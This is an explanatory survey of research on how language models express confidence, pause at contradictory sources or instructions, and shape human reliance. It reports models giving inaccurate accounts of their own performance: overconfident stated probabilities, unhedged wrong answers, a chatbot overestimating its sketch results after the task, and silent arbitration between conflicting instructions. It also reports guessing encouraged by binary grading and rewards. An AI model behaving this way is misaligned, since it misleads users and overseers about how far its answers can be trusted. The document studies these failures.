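# Calibrated uncertainty and pausing at contradictions in AI systems, and their effect on human trust

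## What calibrated uncertainty, pausing and trust mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently even without good grounds for what they write, so a wrong answer often reads much like a right one. Developers and users have tried to address this by training models, or instructing them in the prompt, to state how sure they are and to stop when the material in front of them contradicts itself. The hope is that people will then rely on the answers that deserve it and check the rest. Most of the terms for the model's behavior come from weather forecasting and psychology, while the terms for people's trust come from research on automation.

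### One question, three replies

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) test assistants that answer from company documents. They instruct the grader with a case in which an employee asks an assistant when the company will hold its annual financial report conference. The assistant has an internal memo that gives the date as October 28, 2024, at 10 a.m., and a notice from the company's website that moves the conference to October 29 at 3 p.m. to fit the regulator's schedule.

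An AI system that replies confidently gives only the date and time, October 28 at 10. One that hedges might say, "I'm not sure, but I think it's October 28." One that pauses tells the employee that the memo and the website disagree, gives both dates with their sources, and asks which document the employee wants to follow.

Under Miao and colleagues' rules, an answer must say that a conflict exists and describe it. Even "insufficient information" fails unless the answer gives the conflict as the reason. The confident reply scores zero because it follows the memo and omits the notice, and the hedged reply would also score zero. The hedged reply warns the employee to be careful but doesn't tell her where to look. The reply that pauses does tell her, but it requires another message. Pausing is arguably too cautious here, since the notice describes the conference as rescheduled, and a good human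 assistant would probably answer "October 29" and mention the older memo.

A pause is any stop a model makes before an answer or action to report a problem, request clarification from the user, or decline to answer. Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because the material does not settle the question.

### Calibration

The hedged reply could have stated its confidence as a number, such as 70%. That number is calibrated if about 70% of the answers the model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration therefore applies only to a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

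The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in it that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is their accuracy and conf is their mean confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that the measure ignores direction, so the same value can come from overconfidence (confidence above accuracy), underconfidence (confidence below accuracy) or a mixture. The value also depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall.

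The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between each stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

If a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and six are right, the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30, because all ten answers share one bin. For the Brier score, each right answer has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one has 0.9² = 0.81, so the mean is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60% for all ten, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score 0.24.

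The improvement follows from how the score works. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of *q* gives an expected score of 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*², which is smallest at *q* = 0.6. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the same definition for a model's confidence. Misstating the true chance cannot improve the score on average, which also makes the score attractive as a training reward.

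### Discrimination

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this case to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

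The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, a system that gets six answers right and four wrong has 24 such pairs. If it gives every answer 60% confidence, all 24 pairs tie and its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

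If the model instead states 80% on five answers, of which four are right, and 40% on the other five, of which two are right, it is still perfectly calibrated. But 12 of the 24 pairs are now in the right order, 10 are tied and 2 are in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71. A user with time to check five answers would pick the five at 40% and find three of the four errors. With the constant label, the user would have to pick five at random and would find two errors on average.

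Confidence can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers while being very poorly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. The table applies all four patterns to ten answers, six of them right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
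|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100% on the six right, 99% on the four wrong | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that it equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a remainder that depends only on how often the answers are right. The model that always states 90% scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, and the model that splits its answers between 80% and 40% scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20, where lower is better. An ECE of zero is weak evidence on its own that a model's stated confidence is useful. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) warns of "bucket collapse", in which a model gives every prediction the base rate and the ECE looks excellent.

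The two failures also differ in how easy they are to repair. Once a user learns that 99% means "wrong", they can use the numbers to reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and a developer can relabel them. Relabelling doesn't help when the system always reports 60%, because the number is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### What the model computes and what it tells the user

Most replies don't give a numerical confidence level, and "how sure the model is" can then mean two things. The first is internal confidence, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, which researchers derive from the model's workings or behaviour. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes several ways to get this estimate. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities the model assigns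 to A, B, C and D as its next token (a word or piece of a word). For an open question, they can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "true". They can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree.

Expressed uncertainty is the uncertainty a model states to the user, such as "I'm 70% sure" or "I'm not sure, but". Nothing in how the model works forces this to match its internal confidence. In an illustration by Steyvers and colleagues, the model's internal confidence in answer C is 0.46, but someone who reads only its explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

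Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its internal confidence in each answer, an aim they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores this as one minus the average gap, across the sentences of a reply, between how decisive each sentence sounds and the model's internal confidence in it. A one-sentence reply with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.5 scores 0.6.

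Faithfulness in this sense differs from calibration. A faithful model can still mislead the user by accurately reporting high internal confidence in a falsehood. Hedging more often doesn't make a model more faithful, because a hedge on every reply, like the constant 60%, stays the same whatever the model's internal confidence.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, whether that is accepting, checking or rejecting it. Either can be high while the other is low. A clerk may think poorly of a system but use it because there is no alternative, while a colleague who reports high trust checks every figure. The literature doesn't always separate the two terms. Raees and Papangelis (2026),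 in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that some researchers count the acceptance of advice as "demonstrated trust", so a reported increase in trust may refer to an attitude or an action.

Reliance is easier to observe than trust, but only slightly so outside the laboratory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classify users' replies in recorded conversations as accepting (carrying on), checking ("What is your source?") or challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction). A user who looks the answer up elsewhere without saying so and then carries on would be classified as accepting.

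Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Older automation researchers called them misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is an action rather than a feeling, and that it is typically unintended.

A trustworthy system should aim for appropriate reliance, the researchers' term for accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Maximum trust would be a harmless goal only if the system were never wrong, and no such system is available. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A reader who accepts everything accepts 20 errors. After a bad experience, she accepts only every second answer, without looking closely. On average she now accepts 10 errors and rejects 40 right answers. Her overreliance has halved, but she is no better at telling good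 answers from bad, and restoring her trust would only replace wrongly rejected answers with wrongly accepted ones. She would be far better off rejecting 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 5 of the 80 right ones, and her score on a trust questionnaire might then fall anywhere on the scale.

### Kinds of contradiction

Two claims or instructions contradict each other when they cannot both be true or cannot both be obeyed. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same object under the same conditions, time and measure, and the writer has withdrawn neither. Different population figures for a city in 2010 and 2020, for example, do not contradict each other.

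Instructions can contradict each other. In an example from *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for an email of exactly five sentences, then later in the same request asks for at least ten. One model simply writes an email, while another points out the contradiction and asks which length the user wants. Sometimes a rule of priority settles such conflicts, as when a developer's standing instructions outrank a user's. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) examines the harder case in which the instructions have equal authority. Silent arbitration means that the model follows one of these instructions without telling the user that it conflicted with another, for example by writing five sentences and not mentioning the request for ten.

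Sources can also disagree with each other, as the memo and the website did, and a good reply depends on why. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a classification that distinguishes outdated information, conflicting opinions or research results, and answers that complement each other. A good reply usually gives the newer date and a brief note when a memo is outdated, and presents both sides when research findings conflict. The model doesn't need to pause when the answers are complementary. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adds cases where a document contradicts what the model learned in training. The user can see only the document, so it is especially hard for them to notice when the model silently chooses between the two.

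A question may also rest on a false premise. Someone who asks when Einstein received his second Nobel Prize wrongly assumes there was one, and the model can either correct the assumption or give a date. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) includes test prompts that add conflicting instructions to a false premise, with the developer requiring the model to correct it and the user forbidding the correction.

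Finally, a model can contradict itself. It may do so within one answer, for instance by identifying a bronze vessel as a *zun* and then concluding that it is a *ding*. Contradictions over a longer conversation can be subtler. *RankJudge* (2026) describes an assistant that calls something the "primary factor" and, some turns later, "one of several factors". A model may also answer the same question differently when the user rephrases it. Comparing such repeated answers is also a way to estimate the model's internal confidence.

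### What has to hold for the request to help

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system has to pick it out. In its four-link framework, the system must identify and communicate its uncertainty, and the person must recognise it and act on it.

A longer version of the same chain applies to any request for hedges and pauses. The model needs an internal signal that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it needs to detect real contradictions. Its wording must reflect both, with hedges on the answers that warrant them. Where a hedge is not enough, the model must stop and ask, but not so often that the user loses patience. The person then has to notice the warning, interpret it roughly in line with the model's confidence, and act differently because of it. They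 also need some way to check the answer, because doubt about an answer nobody can verify makes them less confident without helping them find out whether it is right. All of this has to keep working after dozens of warnings.

The chance of failure compounds along such a chain. If the four links in the puzzle framework were the only ones that mattered, and each held independently in 80% of cases, a warning would work 41% of the time.

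## How well a model's words match its chance of being right

A model's token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated answers and the confidence it states when asked all give some indication of when it is wrong, but each misses some kinds of error almost completely. The wording of an ordinary reply is usually less informative than any of these.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

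$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is zero bits when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens split it equally. Averaging the entropy over the tokens of an answer measures the model's uncertainty with little extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities.

Some of this uncertainty is only about phrasing. A model that always names Canberra as Australia's capital may still split its probability between opening with "Canberra" and "The capital". *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) points out that token entropy reflects such choices of wording and doesn't capture the meaning of the answer as a whole.

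Small models tend to skip any reasoning and give each token of a short answer a probability above 0.999, whether the answer is right or wrong, so no threshold on entropy can separate right answers from wrong ones. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the example of a very small Qwen model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Its token entropy was 0.000 bits, which looks like complete certainty, yet five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Those samples presumably came from looser sampling settings, because such a concentrated distribution would otherwise return D nearly every time.

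Larger models can also write falsehoods with low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so an honest refusal looks the same as a confident correct answer. It also reports that when users request citations, false answers tend to have lower entropy than correct ones. Tao, Yeh and colleagues note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) that commercial providers usually withhold token probabilities, so many users could not apply the method anyway.

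### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in phrasing. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, researchers sample *K* answers to the same question. A second model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one. The share of answers in each cluster serves as its probability, and the entropy is then taken over the *M* clusters instead of over tokens:

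$$p_k=\frac{|C_k|}{K},\qquad H_{\mathrm{sem}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\log p_k$$

The five Qwen answers form four clusters, with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their semantic entropy is 1.922 bits, 83% of the maximum for five answers, so this measure shows uncertainty that the token probabilities did not.

Measuring semantic entropy takes several queries per question, plus comparisons between the answers. A more serious limitation is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, because it has absorbed a misconception from its training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With five answers per question, mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, but the spread within each group was so large that the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers based on the model's internal activations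 reached 0.77 to 0.92, so the activations contained information about these errors that repeated answers did not reveal. But such classifiers require access to the model's internals and a supply of answers already marked right or wrong.

Models still give inconsistent answers, even to easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. The leading model scored 92.4%.

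### Asking for a number

Anyone can ask a model to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its answer. This takes a single query and no access to the model's workings, but the model generates the score the same way it generates any other text.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of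 the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

On the unknowable questions, several of the best models stated 25% by default but guessed right more often than that. They may have been giving the odds of a random guess among four options rather than an estimate for their own answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated numbers may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

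Calibration also depends heavily on the task, as results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, show. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the model's average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Most models in the study's June group had been overconfident, one by 29 points, so the newest models were much better calibrated on this task.

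GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents. It gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more. In the audit's "clean" condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. In the "buried" condition, the average confidence was 98.4% and 81.4% were right. Only five buried-condition answers had a confidence between 60% and 89%, and one of them was right, so a lower number may well have been a useful warning. Claude Fable 5 spread its numbers more widely and was close to calibrated in the clean condition.

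The gap was larger still in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or unclearly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine, each with a computer-checked proof. Its mean stated probability was 61.7%, its success rate was 10.3%, and its ECE was 0.513.

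The probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking problems. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems it had rated between 50% and 59%, and 3 of the 8 it had rated between 80% and 89%. The AUROC was 0.714, but this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. A mathematician deciding where to spend computing time would do better with the probabilities than without them, provided she used them only to rank problems. The study's design also somewhat exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because the model chose the problems by its own estimates, which made those it overrated more likely to be included.

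### Confidence before and after a task

Khaitan and colleagues asked for a forecast before the work began. People also tend to be overconfident before a task, but attempting it gives them evidence of how hard it is. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether chatbots use this evidence too. People and four chatbots estimated their scores before and after answering trivia questions, predicting the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches.

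The people and the chatbots were both overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, the people adjusted their estimates. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. The chatbots did not adjust, and if anything became more overconfident. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40.

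That is the most extreme result in the study, and Anthropic's Sonnet was less overconfident than the others. The researchers collected their data over two years with successive versions of each chatbot, all now old. Given the pattern across versions, one bad release is unlikely to explain the result, but we can't infer from it how a late-2026 model would do. A user who asks a chatbot "how did you do?" after a long task may get no better an estimate than by asking beforehand.

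### Hedges that nobody asked for

Few people ask a chatbot for a probability, so most see only the hedges it adds unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such hedges mark errors in five models with downloadable parameters: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model received 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

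Two raters sorted the wording of the answers into three levels. "I think" and "might" counted as hedged. "Likely", "generally" and plain statements counted as qualified, and words such as "definitely" as assertive.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were somewhat informative. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But hedging only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56), because most answers of both kinds had no hedge.

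The study's rates imply that about 200 of the 1,169 answers had a hedge. A reader who checked all of these and accepted everything else would find about 128 errors and miss about 390, three quarters of the total. Checking 200 answers at random would find only about 89.

The models should have hedged far more on the incomplete questions. They asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0%. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated the assumption behind them or mentioned the missing context. Sadi and colleagues link this to evaluations that reward guessing over abstaining.

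The 75.3% figure overstates how many wrong answers sounded fully certain, because an answer with "likely" in it counts as unhedged. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive. The raters also agreed poorly about hedging at first, and reached perfect agreement only after rereading the definitions and rescoring it. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, which raised the error rates. The researchers also asked for concise answers and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, both of which may have reduced hedging. Fixing these problems would probably not turn 0.56 into a strong signal, but other settings could give a somewhat better one. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, the model's own uncertainty was also only a weak sign of its errors.

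In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested proprietary models, which Sadi and colleagues did not, and compared unprompted wording with other signals on the same questions. To turn wording into numbers, they trained a small model on people's ratings of how confident hedged sentences sounded. The table gives AUROCs on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. A dash means they reported no result.

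| Model | Unprompted wording | Stated number | Repeated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording did not indicate which of its answers were right, but it could rank them fairly well when asked to give its confidence as a number. Qwen3-235B's wording and numbers were both of little use, but its repeated answers and token probabilities separated right from wrong quite well. So the usual failure in these models was that their replies left out a usable signal. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, because its wording was more informative than its numbers. GPT-5 mini's high score for wording may be partly due to the scoring, which counts a refusal to answer as zero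 confidence. A model that often refuses can score well without hedging any of the answers it gives.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model could use hedges in its own way and still be informative. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was around 80%, users could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether a phrase goes with the same internal confidence from one task to the next. The test doesn't require the phrase to match ordinary usage or the answers to be right.

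In that paper, Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 question sets. They told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain, so the hedges were partly prompted. For each sentence with a given phrase, they sampled more answers and measured the model's internal confidence as the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences with that phrase to get the phrase's value for that model and question set.

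For GPT-5, these values were off by 0.11 on average on new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 on a different set. "I think" may therefore mean something quite different from one subject to another. Much of the shift follows difficulty, because the same phrase tended to go with lower internal confidence on sets where the model was less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12. But its phrases also had very similar values, which left little room for error and meant that a user would learn little from which phrase the model chose.

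The order of the phrases is much more consistent across question sets when the absence of a hedge counts as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings on different question sets had an average correlation of 0.88 with it included and 0.27 without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.39. With these models, a user can reasonably treat the presence of a hedge as informative, but has much less reason to think that "probably" signals more confidence than "possibly".

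In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) test only how models turn numbers into words. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and asked them to choose one phrase from each of two seven-phrase lists, the first for how likely the event was ("exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain") and the second for how uncertain the forecast was ("completely uncertain" to "completely certain"). The forecast was presented as coming from another system, so the models' confidence in their own answers played no part.

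Here "consistent" means a model chooses the same phrase each time it receives an identical prompt, and "calibrated" means stronger phrases go with larger numbers. The calibration score runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model leaves some phrases unused.

GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent on both lists. It scored 0.96 for calibration on likelihood and 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. Most models used phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary statistics directly did not help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

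The uncertainty scores are low partly because of how the test worked. A model lost marks for never using "completely uncertain", but the phrase would have been an odd description of any of the simulated forecasts, since even the widest had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the forecast instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A model that can translate "85%" into suitable words may do much worse at conveying how certain that estimate is.

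### Chatbots in everyday use

Laboratory tests mostly use questions with one fixed answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day, including some about rules that change or differ between places. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* includes communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations under "transparency", and defines "consistency" as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

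The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026. It covers 22 questions over ten weeks, and fact checkers scored the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The answers that failed often left out a caveat. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, and some presented outdated information as current.

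A general "I'm not sure" would not have helped these users much. Someone in Scotland who asks about a benefit needs to know that the rule she has just read applies only in England, and a confidence score for the whole answer doesn't include that information.

Full Fact also found inconsistent sourcing and a few clear failures of consistency, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Changes from day to day are harder to interpret than disagreement among samples taken at the same moment, since the facts, the search results or the model itself may have changed in between. A person who asks once sees only one answer, and unless that answer expresses uncertainty, she cannot tell that the chatbot might have answered differently the next day.

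## What prompts and training change in how models express uncertainty

Models often leave doubt out of their replies because developers have mostly graded them in ways that give no credit for expressing it. Asking models in the prompt to express doubt brings some of it back, and training brings back much more, at least in the small models that researchers have trained this way.

### Why guessing pays

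In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Some facts in those documents, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one of them once or never has little basis for predicting it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

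Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

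The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point to a problem in WildBench's rubric, which gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. A judge that follows the rubric may therefore rank an honest "I don't know" below a falsehood. This is an inference from the rubric's wording, not from the judge's actual scores.

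Human raters can also push models toward sounding certain. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of replies, and if raters tend to choose the more decisive reply, the model learns to be decisive whether or not it is right. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues in which models put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty, though that result alone doesn't establish whether raters were the cause.

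Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Kalai and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Its GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gives almost four wrong answers for every right one.

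### The threshold rule

The proposed remedy is familiar from school exams: deduct points for errors, and tell the test-taker how many. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

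This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a mistake because a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds. The 2026 version gives 3.) The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

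With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5 mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −56.2. This reverses their ranking, though GPT-5 mini would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

How much grading affects a model depends on whether the influence is direct or indirect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their influence is mostly indirect, because people use the scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models. For models that reason step by step, however, the link can be direct. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, which is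 the same marking scheme the benchmarks use.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this effect in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and its accuracy there rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, it had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA. A model would get these scores if it were right 63% of the time and stated 100% confidence in practically every answer. On six other question sets, its accuracy barely changed, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

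### Asking for doubt in the prompt

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: "03-07" (7 March or 3 July), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Asking models to hedge works better than this example suggests. Tao and colleagues asked several models the same questions with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They scored the wording the same way as in their comparison of unprompted hedges. The table shows the change on SimpleQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions.

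| Model | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | PopQA, ECE | PopQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.71 |

Both measures improved for all three models, and also on a third question set. For Qwen3-235B, a one-sentence instruction turned wording that was no better than chance into a fairly useful signal. The instruction did very little for gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, where the model still sounded far too sure (ECE of 0.63).

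Some of the improvement may come from refusals, which can raise the AUROC and which Tao and colleagues leave out of the ECE. If the instruction led a model to decline more of the questions it would have got wrong, users might be happy, but that wouldn't mean the model was hedging better.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) finds that prompting helps only slightly. Its faithfulness score weights each level of internal confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain or hedges at random gets about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one gets 1. On PopQA, three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 by default and between 0.55 and 0.59 when asked to hedge.

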